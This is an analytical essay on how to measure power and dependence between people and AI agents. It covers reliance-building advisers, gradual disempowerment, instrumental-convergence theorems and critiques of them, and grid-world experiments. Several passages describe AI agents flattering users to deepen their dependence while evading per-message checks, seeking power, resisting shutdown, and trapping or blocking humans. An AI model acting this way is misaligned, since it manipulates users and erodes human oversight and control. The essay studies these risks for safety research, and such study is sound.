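Oberman proves that the guarantee never rises as ε rises, provided that the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done on her own. This condition also ensures that influence never hurts the adviser. Without it, an adviser that wants her to do A but can only recommend B would be worse off if she listened more.

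Even a small ε can allow a large loss when mistakes are permanent. Suppose a person gets 1 per period and has a discount factor γ of 0.9, so that her prospects are worth 10, and 5% of her behaviour follows the advice (ε = 0.05). If following bad advice loses her only that period's 1, the worst adviser can reduce her prospects by 0.5. If following it once leaves her with nothing in every later period, the worst adviser can reduce them by 3.1. Oberman's general upper limit on the loss, ε/(1 − γ)², is 5 here.

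### Reliance that grows with use

The calculation of the guarantee holds ε fixed, but Oberman's main point is that the adviser's own messages can raise it. His equation for reliance is

ε(next round) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε).

Here δ is the fraction of reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. The factor 1 − ε is the share of her behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so the same message adds less reliance as she becomes more dependent.

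Suppose the owner under ADVICE starts with reliance ε = 0.8, η is 0.1 every month and none of her reliance fades. Her reliance rises to 0.82 after one month and 0.94 after a year, and the probability that she can secure an order for A falls from 0.2 to 0.06 over the year. If 5% of her reliance fades each month (δ = 0.05), it settles at η/(η + δ) = 0.67, below where it started.

The adviser may build reliance even if its only goal is approval. Oberman assumes that people give higher ratings to an adviser they already rely on. Suppose a flattering message lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1 today because it is slightly less useful. For a person who starts with no reliance, the message also raises ε by 0.1, which adds 0.1 of approval in every later round. With a discount factor of γ, those gains total 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ), which is more than the 0.1 lost today if γ is above 0.5.

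At γ = 0.55, the adviser's best strategy is to send two flattering messages and then stop, which leaves reliance at 0.19. At γ = 0.9, the adviser keeps sending them until the person follows at least eight-ninths of its advice. A message can build reliance even if it recommends what the person was already going to do, so someone who checked each recommendation for bad advice would find nothing wrong.

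Oberman calls the equation a caricature. It uses one number, η, for reliance, although people may trust an assistant about routes but not about money. More importantly, η doesn't depend on whether the advice is good. That suits a worst-case analysis, but a real owner might well stop listening after a few bad deliveries.

### The kind adviser

Suppose an adviser always recommends what the person would have done anyway. In the two-task example, she does the hard task every time and gets 1 per round, as she would alone. But if she has come to follow 80% of the adviser's recommendations, her guarantee is only 0.2, because she would do the easy task four times out of five if the adviser began recommending it.

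Oberman also defines an overall index of disempowerment, which gives credit for actual help. Here the credit cancels the loss and the index is zero, so it is a poor guide to whether she could resist. Her results show how the relationship is going, while the guarantee shows how much she would suffer if the adviser changed. The guarantee is closer to Pettit's concern because it is low whether or not anyone takes advantage of that.

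Her results alone can't show how much of her behaviour follows the advice, just as the Senate's voting record couldn't show who was copying whom. To find out, someone would have to change the advice and see what she does.

### What the owner can secure

In the purchasing case, the owner's guarantee depends on what she wants. Suppose first that she wants every order to go to A. Under ADVICE, the worst agent always recommends another supplier. She follows the recommendation in 80% of months, so she can secure A with probability 0.2. Under DELEGATION, the worst agent orders from B every month, so her guarantee is 0.

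Now suppose she is happy with A or B but wants to avoid C and D, perhaps because their goods are unsafe. Under ADVICE, the worst agent recommends C or D every month, and she avoids them with probability 0.2. Under DELEGATION, the agent can't order from either, so she avoids them with certainty.

| What the owner wants | Without an agent | ADVICE | DELEGATION |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order from A | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
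| No order from C or D | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

DELEGATION protects the owner completely if every order it permits is acceptable to her, but gives her no protection if the agent can choose an unacceptable one. Under ADVICE, her own judgement protects her weakly in both cases. An owner who can list the unacceptable suppliers in advance may therefore keep more power by handing over a restricted budget than by asking for advice.

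These figures assume that the owner leaves the budget in place and doesn't change how often she listens. If she could reliably withdraw the budget before a bad order went out, she could secure A under DELEGATION too.

### When institutions stop needing people

Emerson meant his theory to cover groups as well as individuals, so it also applies to the power people have over the institutions they live under. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even incremental progress in AI could lead people to lose this power permanently, without any sudden takeover. Firms now need human labour and thought, and governments need taxpayers and officials, which gives both a reason to serve human interests. That reason weakens as AI systems replace people in these roles.

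Suppose a firm and its workers bargain over how to divide a gain of $1,000, and the workers have no other source of income. If the firm can earn nothing without them, they get $500. If it could earn $900 using AI systems alone, they get $50. The workers' skills are the same in both cases, but in the second the firm depends on them much less.

Emerson's remedies for dependence work poorly when AI systems can replace workers. A strike succeeds by denying an employer other sources of labour, but a union can't recruit AI systems. Workers could depend less on employers by owning some of the systems, but those without savings would have trouble buying them.

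One objection is that people would keep control if AI systems did what people wanted, no matter how much of the work those systems did. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents Kulveit and colleagues' argument as further support for a prediction in Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. Christiano was describing misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those people intended. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the problem remains even if each system is aligned with its user and developer. He expects people to hand over more and more power voluntarily, in a vicious cycle, until AI systems control most real resources.

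Part of this disagreement is about whether the concern is people's power relative to AI agents or relative to the other people who own them. An agent that reliably obeys its owner does not reduce what she can secure against it. But a clerk can still lose his bargaining power if his employer has an equally obedient agent and no longer needs him, so aligning agents with their owners does not protect him.

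*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different assumption, shared by Kulveit and colleagues' argument and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. Progress might instead stall while institutions still need people, because unemployed workers buy less and may vote for strict limits on AI, and chip factories need stable states around them. This is a good objection to a forecast of total disempowerment, but it doesn't refute the mechanism, since people could lose a good deal of bargaining power before progress stopped.

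It is also uncertain how far people's political rights depend on the state needing them. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their taxpayers, and some give their citizens little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. People who win rights while a state needs them may therefore keep those rights after the need has gone, though Norway still needs its people for nearly everything except oil revenue.

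### Worst cases and moving baselines

A guarantee can be far more pessimistic than the facts warrant. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the owner's agent is hostile and always steers orders away from A, and otherwise it favours A as she does. A then gets the order with probability 0.992 under ADVICE and 0.99 under DELEGATION, but her guarantees are still 0.2 and 0. These guarantees would be the same if the agent were certain to be hostile, so they can't help her decide which agent to trust.

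Taken literally, the worst case would also leave almost everyone powerless. Any driver could run down a pedestrian, so no pedestrian could guarantee that she will get across the road. Pettit's concern with people who can interfere *with impunity* suggests a sensible limit. A driver who hits someone on purpose goes to prison, which makes the pedestrian more secure than someone whose attacker would face no penalty. An owner applying the same limit to an AI agent would have to know what would stop the agent from acting against her, and how reliably.

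Oberman's definition is also pessimistic because it assumes that the person learns nothing from the advice when she makes her own choice. A real driver told to leave the motorway might infer that there is traffic ahead and pick a different exit. Oberman shows that a person who reasons like this can guarantee at least as much as one who doesn't, so his figures may overstate her loss. It is an open question whether her guarantee always declines as her reliance grows.

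But the model leaves out that people may lose skills they no longer use, which could make things worse. Oberman measures every loss against what the person could do alone at the start. Suppose the owner could originally identify the cheapest supplier in 90% of months, but can do so in only 60% after two years of advice. If she follows the agent in 80% of months and the worst agent never names the cheapest supplier, her guarantee of buying from that supplier falls from 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

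Her loss has grown from 0.72 to 0.78 when measured against her original ability. It is only 0.48 when measured against her present ability, so someone who updated the baseline would conclude that she had regained power when she had become less capable. Keeping the original baseline avoids that mistake, but it attributes to the agent any skill she would have lost anyway, for instance because the market became more complicated. A better comparison would be with similar owners who never used an agent.

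## Whether power can be ranked without knowing anyone's goals

An owner who doesn't know what goal her AI agent will have might still be able to predict that it will seek power. If power helps with almost any goal, an agent with an unknown goal should usually choose the option that gives it more power. To make this prediction, she would need a ranking of options by power that doesn't depend on the goal. Researchers disagree about how many real choices such a ranking could cover, and about whether it would predict what agents do.

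Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of it in 2012. A destroyed agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips, so an agent with either goal has a reason to protect itself. Bostrom also argued that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. If he is right, people can't infer an agent's goal from its intelligence, and instrumental convergence may be one of the few ways to predict its behaviour.

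### A vote among goals

Turner and colleagues, who devised POWER, also proved theorems about which choices are best for most goals. Suppose an agent must choose between two budgets. One can be spent only with supplier A, the other with either B or C, and the agent can't switch suppliers after the first order. If A is worth 3 to the agent's goal, B 2 and C 1, the agent should take the budget for A. But there are six ways to assign the numbers 3, 2 and 1 to the suppliers, and A gets the 3 in only two of them. In the other four, the agent should take the budget for B or C.

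The theorem generalises this count. One choice leads to a copy of another's options if swapping some states in pairs, and leaving the rest alone, turns everything the agent could do after the second choice into something it could do after the first. Here, swapping A and B turns the budget for A into part of the budget for B or C. Swapping the values of A and B likewise turns each goal that favours A into a different goal that favours the larger set, so at least as many goals favour the larger set as favour A.

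In this theorem, "most" means only that, for any reward function, at least as many of its reassignments strictly favour the larger set as strictly favour the smaller one. The two counts can be equal, but if the larger set adds something that is the best choice for some goal, then for some reward functions more reassignments favour the larger set. Every reassignment counts equally, however likely anyone is to build an agent with that goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice.

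Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* uses "most" differently, to mean most goals with a short description. This leaves out goals that amount to an arbitrary list of numbers, which nobody is likely to give an agent. But the answer then depends on the language used to describe the goals, and the definition still includes goals such as "shut yourself down".

### The environments the theorem covers

The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states and that the agent can see the whole state and always follows the best policy for its goal. The version that holds for every discount factor also requires an exact copy and a fork where the agent can reach the states on either side only by choosing that side now. If the agent could exchange its budget for the other one next month, this version wouldn't apply.

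Turner and colleagues describe these conditions as hard to satisfy. They also give a second version of their result, for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. This version requires a match only between the patterns an agent can settle into permanently, and many more environments meet that condition. Shutdown counts as just one such pattern if the agent can never leave it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who moves into a ghost ends in a single "game over" state, while one who turns away can still settle into thousands of others. Most ways of reassigning rewards to the game's states, with its rules unchanged, therefore favour staying alive.

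These results don't follow simply from defining power as something useful, because an agent can be more likely to choose the option with less POWER. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one road leads to three final destinations and another leads more directly to two of the same three. With independent random rewards, the road to three has a POWER of 3/4 and the road to two has a POWER of 2/3. But in two cases out of three, the best destination is one that the more direct road reaches, so the agent takes that road.

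They also warn that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI agents will seek power, and that real agents rarely see everything or act optimally. Turner later extended the results beyond optimal agents to "retargetable" decision procedures, whose settings can be changed to aim them at different outcomes.

### Four ways to compare attainable sets

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a more general approach that doesn't treat a goal as a sum of rewards over time. He represents a goal by assigning each final outcome a number between 0 and 1, and assumes that the agent maximises the expected value of that number. He then makes three assumptions about an agent whose goal is unknown, which he calls a random agent: every reassignment of the numbers to outcomes is equally likely, no range of goals is impossible, and the agent isn't indifferent between all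 outcomes.

In his analysis, an option gives an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of outcome probabilities. He defines "wider" in four ways and proves a result about how a random agent would choose under each definition.

| Relation | When X gives more power than Y | A random agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X's attainable set contains all of Y's and more | More likely to be X |
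| Interiority | Y's attainable set lies inside X's without touching its edge | X, with probability 1 |
| Inclusion after relabelling | X's set contains all of Y's and more once we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely to be X as Y |
| Interiority after relabelling | Y's set lies inside X's, off its edge, once we relabel the outcomes | More likely to be X |

Adding C to the permitted suppliers under DELEGATION is an example of inclusion. An agent whose goal favours C benefits, while one whose goal favours A or B is unaffected. A random agent is therefore more likely, but not certain, to choose the longer list.

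To illustrate interiority, suppose an owner follows 80% of her agent's recommendations and otherwise picks one of the four suppliers at random. Whatever the agent recommends, each supplier's chance of getting the order is then between 5% and 85%. If she started following every recommendation, the agent could push any supplier's chance above or below that range. An agent with any preference among the suppliers would gain from this change, so a random agent would choose it.

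Relabelling lets us compare options that lead to different outcomes. A budget that can be spent on A or B has the same power as one that can be spent on C or D, and a random agent is equally likely to choose either budget. But having more options after relabelling doesn't always make a contract more attractive to a random agent. In a version of Tarsney's counterexample, A, B and C are suppliers. Under a fixed contract, A gets the order with probability 1/2, B with 1/3 and C with 1/6. Under a flexible contract, the agent can give A a probability of 1/3 and B 1/2, or A 1/6 and B 2/3, with C still at 1/6. Swapping the labels A and B turns the fixed contract into the first of the flexible contract's two options. But an agent that prefers A to B will choose the fixed contract, and one that prefers B to A will choose the flexible one. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference,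 so it is equally likely to choose either contract.

Tarsney argues that inclusion and interiority explain several goals that others had proposed as instrumentally convergent. A surviving agent can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed, so survival leaves its attainable set at least as large. Free information can't shrink the set either, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money and computing power fit less well, because it is an idealisation to suppose they help with every goal.

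### Why the purchasing arrangements have no ranking

Most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, and Tarsney's relations often can't rank them. In the purchasing case, the agent under ADVICE can produce any probabilities that give A at least a 0.2 chance of the order. Under DELEGATION, it can divide the probability between A and B in any way, but C and D always get 0. Neither attainable set contains the other, because the agent can make an order from B certain only under DELEGATION and can give C a chance only under ADVICE. This is why Oberman's comparison couldn't rank the two.

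Relabelling the suppliers doesn't make either set fit inside the other. DELEGATION's set can't fit inside ADVICE's, because the agent can make either of two outcomes certain under DELEGATION but only one under ADVICE. Nor can ADVICE's set fit inside DELEGATION's, since under ADVICE the agent can spread the order's probability over four suppliers, compared with only two under DELEGATION.

Tarsney proves that no ranking of every pair of options can support even the weakest prediction, that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option. His proof compares two options. With four outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets the agent raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each.

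An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the rest worth 1, should rule out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, should raise the probability of the good outcome, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. So the option a random agent is more likely to choose depends on how common each kind of agent is, which his three assumptions do not specify.

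ADVICE and DELEGATION are another such pair. Suppose an agent could choose which of the two arrangements to work under, and tossed a coin whenever both suited its goal equally well. The table shows how often it would choose each.

| What the four suppliers are worth to the agent's goal | Chooses ADVICE | Chooses DELEGATION |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random numbers between 0 and 1 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
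| One, at random, is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| One, at random, is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The hard-to-please agents in the middle row need ADVICE if they want C or D, need DELEGATION if they want B, and are indifferent if they want A. The easy-to-please agents in the bottom row care about the choice only if they want to avoid supplier A, which only DELEGATION lets them do completely. Adding a tiny share of agents with every other possible goal would satisfy all of Tarsney's assumptions and barely change these percentages.

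Any ranking of the two arrangements would therefore give the wrong prediction for one of these groups of agents. ADVICE scored higher on POWER, 0.74 to 0.67, only because we had assumed that each supplier's worth was an independent random number. An owner can make a similar assumption and get a ranking only if she knows something about the goals her agent might have.

### When near-absolute power is available

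The gaps in the ranking matter less if an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The attainable set then includes everything, so no other option serves any goal better. An owner who followed every recommendation would give her agent absolute power over the monthly order, and whatever its goal, the agent would do at least as well as under ADVICE or DELEGATION. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in what an agent can attain only slightly affect how well it can achieve its goal.

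How much an agent would risk for such power still depends on its goal. Suppose an agent under DELEGATION could try to take complete control of purchasing, but would get an outcome worth 0 if it failed. If the agent values C at 1 and A and B at 0.9 each, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 10%. If it values A and B at 0.1 each instead, the attempt is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is below 90%.

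Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be a good guide to how agents will behave if they have superhuman abilities and a realistic chance of near-absolute power, unless they already expect to do very well without that power or would have to sacrifice a lot to seek it. He thinks it may be of little use in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power is risky. Similarly, Turner reports that as the amount of power at stake grows, a larger proportion of a retargetable procedure's settings lead to power-seeking.

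### Whether power is useful by definition

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow objects that power can easily be defined so that it is always useful. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then of course it is valuable. By the same reasoning, birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are valuable whatever one's goals, provided one gives up nothing to get them, but this doesn't show that intelligent machines will pursue them.

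Defining power as having more options avoids this triviality, but Gallow points out that more options aren't always better. A long menu takes longer to read, and people may resent a neighbour who has many more options than they do. The theorems leave out such drawbacks unless someone includes them in the outcomes.

Tarsney replies that his results are simple but informative. An option that is better by interiority is worth some risk to any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes, so the results predict that agents will make sacrifices to gain that kind of power. His definitions don't refer to the agent's goals, unlike the definition in Gallow's example. This is a fair answer to the charge of triviality, but it doesn't show how often agents face choices that his relations can rank.

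Gallow's calculations raise a further problem. He supposes that an agent's desires are random and independent across all the ways the world could turn out. In a one-off choice, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options. With three or more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance, because such an option is more often the best available (and also more often the worst). The effect can be small. In his three-option example, the probabilities of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

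Gallow also finds a bias towards options that allow more choices later, and another towards preserving one's present desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. An agent that improves its own thinking may even leave more to chance, since it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards.

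Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions partly because they define outcomes differently. Gallow thinks an agent might care about how a result came about, such as whether B won an order through honest advice or a stolen password. If so, options that begin with different choices never share an outcome, so the set of outcomes attainable from one can't contain the set attainable from another. Of Tarsney's four relations, only inclusion after relabelling can then apply, and it implies only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option as the less powerful one.

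### From what would help to what an agent will do

Having a billion dollars would help most people with most of their plans, but few people try to become billionaires. Gallow uses this example to distinguish whether something is useful to have from whether it is worth pursuing, which also depends on the effort, the chance of failure and the alternatives. He rejects the reply that a superintelligent agent would find the drawbacks small, because what counts as a drawback depends on what the agent wants, so the reply assumes something about its desires.

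In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that some things would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. The strongest is that they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that predictions of catastrophe depend on the strongest claim, and that the leading arguments fail to establish it.

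One difficulty he raises is that agents have several goals at once. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Similarly, the password to the ordering system would help the owner's agent with almost any purchasing goal, but an agent that also values honesty wouldn't necessarily steal the password, let alone use it to lock the owner out.

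The theorems allow for agents with several goals, since one reward function can include them all. If an agent values honesty, being honest is part of what makes an outcome good. But then the bank robbery example raises the question of which reward functions agents are likely to have, and the theorems don't answer it. Tarsney suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than drawn to it. Under that assumption, power could still be the more likely choice overall. Thorstad argues that we do know something about these agents' preferences, because people design and train them.

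### What a count of goals can predict

Thorstad makes this objection to Turner and colleagues' method of counting the possible goals that favour an action. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who would rather rob her, but this doesn't show that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of reassignments that favour a crime without making him any more dangerous. If an agent's training makes some goals far more likely than others, the number of possible goals that favour an action is a poor guide to its probability.

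He also gives an example in which counting reward functions leads to a strange result. Instead of an off switch, designers give an agent access to "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that is absurd because one way of counting sheep is much like another, then the number of states is also a poor reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

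The same problem arose when three trading names of one warehouse counted as three suppliers. One solution is to consider only goals that treat all of Dreamland's states alike, so that they count as a single outcome. Shutdown and Dreamland would then both rank below a world with many outcomes that matter to agents. But deciding which differences agents are likely to care about already requires an assumption about their goals.

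Thorstad's remaining objection is that resisting shutdown is not the same as disempowering people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Gallow suggests that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

Defenders of the theorems can accept much of this. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney adds that the exact odds matter little when the stakes are so high, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry people. That is a good reason to study the risk, but it isn't evidence that the chance is 50%. The theorems describe what agents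 with unknown goals would do if every reassignment of a goal were equally likely, and the critics are right that training may make some reassignments much more likely than others.

### The evidence that would settle the dispute

Both sides want to know more about the goals that training produces. Tarsney asks for well-supported assumptions about how likely each goal is and what an agent would risk by seeking power. Gallow calls for more careful empirical work and less speculation. Thorstad thinks the argument needs specific assumptions about how an AI system is built, how well it can learn values and what environments it trains in.

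He offers a small piece of evidence. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise a bad way of pursuing a stated goal, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do with real access, because the model gave up nothing by writing a good answer.

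A better test would train agents for many different tasks, then let each one either finish its task directly or first give something up to gain access it didn't need. If agents trained for unrelated tasks usually chose the access, and gave up more for it when it opened up more outcomes, Thorstad would have to explain why such different training led to the same behaviour. If they usually finished the task directly, the theorems would be a poor guide to trained agents, even if the mathematics is correct. Researchers couldn't safely offer the agents near-absolute power, though, which is where Tarsney expects the prediction to be strongest.

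## Whether one party's gain is another's loss

If an AI agent can gain power only by taking it from someone else, it could come into conflict with people even if its goals have nothing to do with theirs. Sociologists have argued since the 1950s about whether one party can gain power only if another loses it.

### Mills and Parsons

In *The Power Elite* (1956), C. Wright Mills argued that a small circle of corporate, military and political leaders made the most important decisions in the United States, and that most citizens had little say in them. Talcott Parsons, reviewing the book the following year, objected that Mills treated power as zero-sum, meaning that the amount is fixed and whatever one group has, others lack. Parsons thought a society has to produce power before anyone can divide it, just as it has to produce wealth. For example, people who accept common decisions can build a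 railway that none of them could build alone.

Parsons later compared power with money. A bank lends out much of what its customers deposit, but the customers can still spend their balances, so lending increases the amount of money in use. Similarly, trusted leaders can commit a community to large projects without everyone's consent to each step. If people stop trusting them, the community can do less, much as a bank run destroys credit.

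Parsons is right about projects that everyone wants. But someone still has to choose the railway's route, and two towns that each want the only station can't both get it. Cooperation can make a group more capable while a few of its members take control of what it does. Parsons's point therefore doesn't refute Mills's claim about the United States.

### The same change under different measures

Some measures make power zero-sum by definition. Shapley-Shubik shares always add up to one, so one voter's share can grow only if another's shrinks. CINC scores also add up to one, so if North and South both doubled everything they had, their scores would stay at 0.40 and 0.60.

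Other measures of voting power don't have a fixed total. Suppose three shareholders have one vote each and can pass a motion only if all of them agree. If the other two vote by tossing coins, a shareholder's vote decides the result only when both of them vote yes, with probability 1/4. Under majority rule, her vote decides the result when the other two disagree, with probability 1/2. Switching to majority rule therefore doubles each shareholder's chance of deciding the result, although each still has a Shapley-Shubik share of 1/3.

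If power is what a party can secure even when the others oppose it, however, all three shareholders lose power when the rule changes from unanimity to majority. Each could block any motion before the change, but now none of them can block or pass anything alone. The same change in the rules can therefore increase everyone's power, reduce it or leave it unchanged, depending on the measure.

Two parties' attainable sets can also grow together. If a fifth supplier opens, the owner in the purchasing case has another firm to buy from, and under ADVICE her agent has another firm to recommend. But two parties can't both be able to guarantee incompatible outcomes. If the agent can make sure that B gets the order whatever the owner does, the owner can't make sure that A gets it. Whether power is zero-sum therefore depends on which outcomes are being considered.

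### A human and an AI in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022), Edouard Harris and Simon Suo measured how often a position that gives one agent more POWER gives another less. Their two agents, H for a human and A for a powerful AI, move around a simulated maze with 31 open cells. A state consists of both agents' positions, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 states.

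With two agents, each one's POWER depends on what the other does, so Harris and Suo trained them in a fixed order:

1. They drew a reward function for H and another for A, giving each state a random reward between 0 and 1. To make the goals unrelated, they drew the two independently.
2. They trained H to find its best policy in a fixed environment, as if nobody had built A yet.
3. They froze H's policy and trained A to find its best policy against it. This reflects their assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that they would seem to stand still.
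4. They averaged each agent's results over many pairs of reward functions to get its POWER in every state.

They then calculated the correlation between H's POWER and A's across all the states. A correlation of 1 would mean that the agents' POWER always rises and falls together. A correlation of −1 would mean that whenever one agent's POWER is higher, the other's is lower by a proportional amount.

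| Correlation when goals are unrelated | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (discount factor 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (discount factor 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative. Among short-sighted agents, H has the most POWER when it stands at a junction and A is in a dead end. A's POWER also depends on A's own position, but H's position has little effect on A's POWER unless the agents can block each other.

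Blocking, which prevents the agents from sharing a cell, makes the correlation less negative for short-sighted agents because neither can move freely when the other is next to it. In one state where they are adjacent, blocking reduces H's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640. Both agents therefore have a reason to keep apart.

Far-sighted agents have a stronger reason for conflict. A's POWER is highest in the states where it will soon be able to trap H in the maze's dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo noticed in informal tests that this advantage appeared rather suddenly once the discount factor was above about 0.9.

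The agents' interests conflict even when they can walk through each other, because each reward depends on both positions. H's goal might be for H to stand in a corner while A stands in the centre, and A can prevent this by leaving the centre. If each reward depended only on that agent's own position, and neither agent could block the other, the correlation would be zero. The goals in the experiment are unrelated, but they concern the same outcomes, like two people's independent preferences about where to place a single order.

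The conflict can disappear when the agents' goals overlap. In an earlier experiment in the same series, on a grid of nine cells, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5 when their goals were unrelated and 1 when they were identical. When the experimenters gave the agents identical goals in some trials and unrelated ones in the rest, the correlation in POWER reached zero once the correlation between the goals was about 0.2.

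These results don't show that power is a fixed quantity. Even at a correlation of −0.54, differences in A's POWER account for less than 30% of the variation in H's. The correlation also compares positions within a world that already contains A, so it doesn't measure how much H lost when A arrived. And H keeps following a policy it learned before A existed, whereas real people would notice they were being trapped and try something else.

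### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI that is trying to help one person can reduce another person's power. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, studied grid worlds with an assistant, a user it is meant to help and a bystander. They say the assistant disempowers the bystander if its efforts to empower the user reduce the bystander's rewards and her influence over the environment.

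The user and the bystander aren't competing. In one grid, each has to touch a key and then reach a star, and both can stand on the star at once. The assistant doesn't know their goals. It learns by trial and error to increase an estimate of the user's empowerment, calculated as if the user moved at random.

The user starts trapped in a corner. The assistant learns to free the user by pushing a box to the right, which blocks the hallway the bystander needs. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by moving out of the way, and it could have pulled the box back afterwards. But it gains nothing by keeping the hallway open, because its objective doesn't include the bystander.

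Changing what the assistant could do didn't solve the problem. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. An assistant with no body, which could move any box from a distance, also disempowered the bystander. When Yang and colleagues let such an assistant freeze the bystander for four time steps, it learned to do so more often as training went on. They got similar results when they replaced the estimate of empowerment with three other measures of the user's range of outcomes, including the number of states the user could reach.

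Yang and colleagues then varied the positions of the key and the goals in the first grid to make 110 layouts. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there. Every layout had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so the result is less general than it may seem. They designed the environment with a bottleneck, a hallway that only one person could pass through at a time, and they say disempowerment depends on having one. In another of their examples, the assistant opens up more of the grid for both people.

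One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. It also raised the bystander's rewards but significantly reduced the user's. A user who paid for the assistant might not accept that reduction.

A simple sum also allows one party's gain to offset an equal loss to another. If the assistant took the bystander's last bit of empowerment and gave the user two more bits, the sum would rise, even though the bystander could no longer affect anything.

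### Counting the goals a person can attain

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed a measure of human power that gives more weight to people with little power. They revised it in August 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They want an AI to choose actions based on how those actions affect people's power, without having to know what any individual wants.

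A goal, in their theory, is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. Their first step is to work out how well she could attain each possible goal *g* from the present state *s*:

- C(s, g) = 1 if the goal is already met;
- C(s, g) = 0 if everything has ended without the goal being met;
- otherwise, C(s, g) = γ × average of C(next state, g).

C is the probability that she would attain the goal if she pursued it, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. The average depends on a model of how she would behave, including her mistakes and what she expects other people to do. An option she would never find therefore adds nothing to her power.

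The second step combines these chances into her individual power, in bits:

I = log₂ [sum over all goals of C^ζ].

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, if she can choose between two goals and be sure of attaining either, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2, so she has 1 bit. If she has a chance of 1/2 of attaining each of four goals, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so she has 0 bits.

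They derive this formula from axioms. One lets us ignore, when comparing two situations, any goal the person could attain equally well in both, which leads to a sum over goals. Another, "reliability preference", makes the exponent greater than 1. Under this axiom, a person gains power if her chance of attaining a likelier goal rises and her chance of attaining a less likely one falls by the same amount. The logarithm comes from requiring that power over unrelated matters add up. Someone with two certain options in one matter and four in another has eight combinations, or 3 bits of power, which is the sum of 1 bit from the first matter and 2 bits from the second.

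Reliability preference is the most debatable of these, since some people would rather have a slim chance at many things than a good chance at a few. Changing ζ can change which of two positions has more power. Heitzig and Potham designed the measure for people, but we can apply it to the agent in the purchasing case by treating an order from each supplier as a goal and ignoring delay. With ζ = 2, the agent has log₂(1 + 3 × 0.8²) = 1.55 bits under ADVICE and 1 bit under DELEGATION. DELEGATION would score higher if ζ were above about 4.9.

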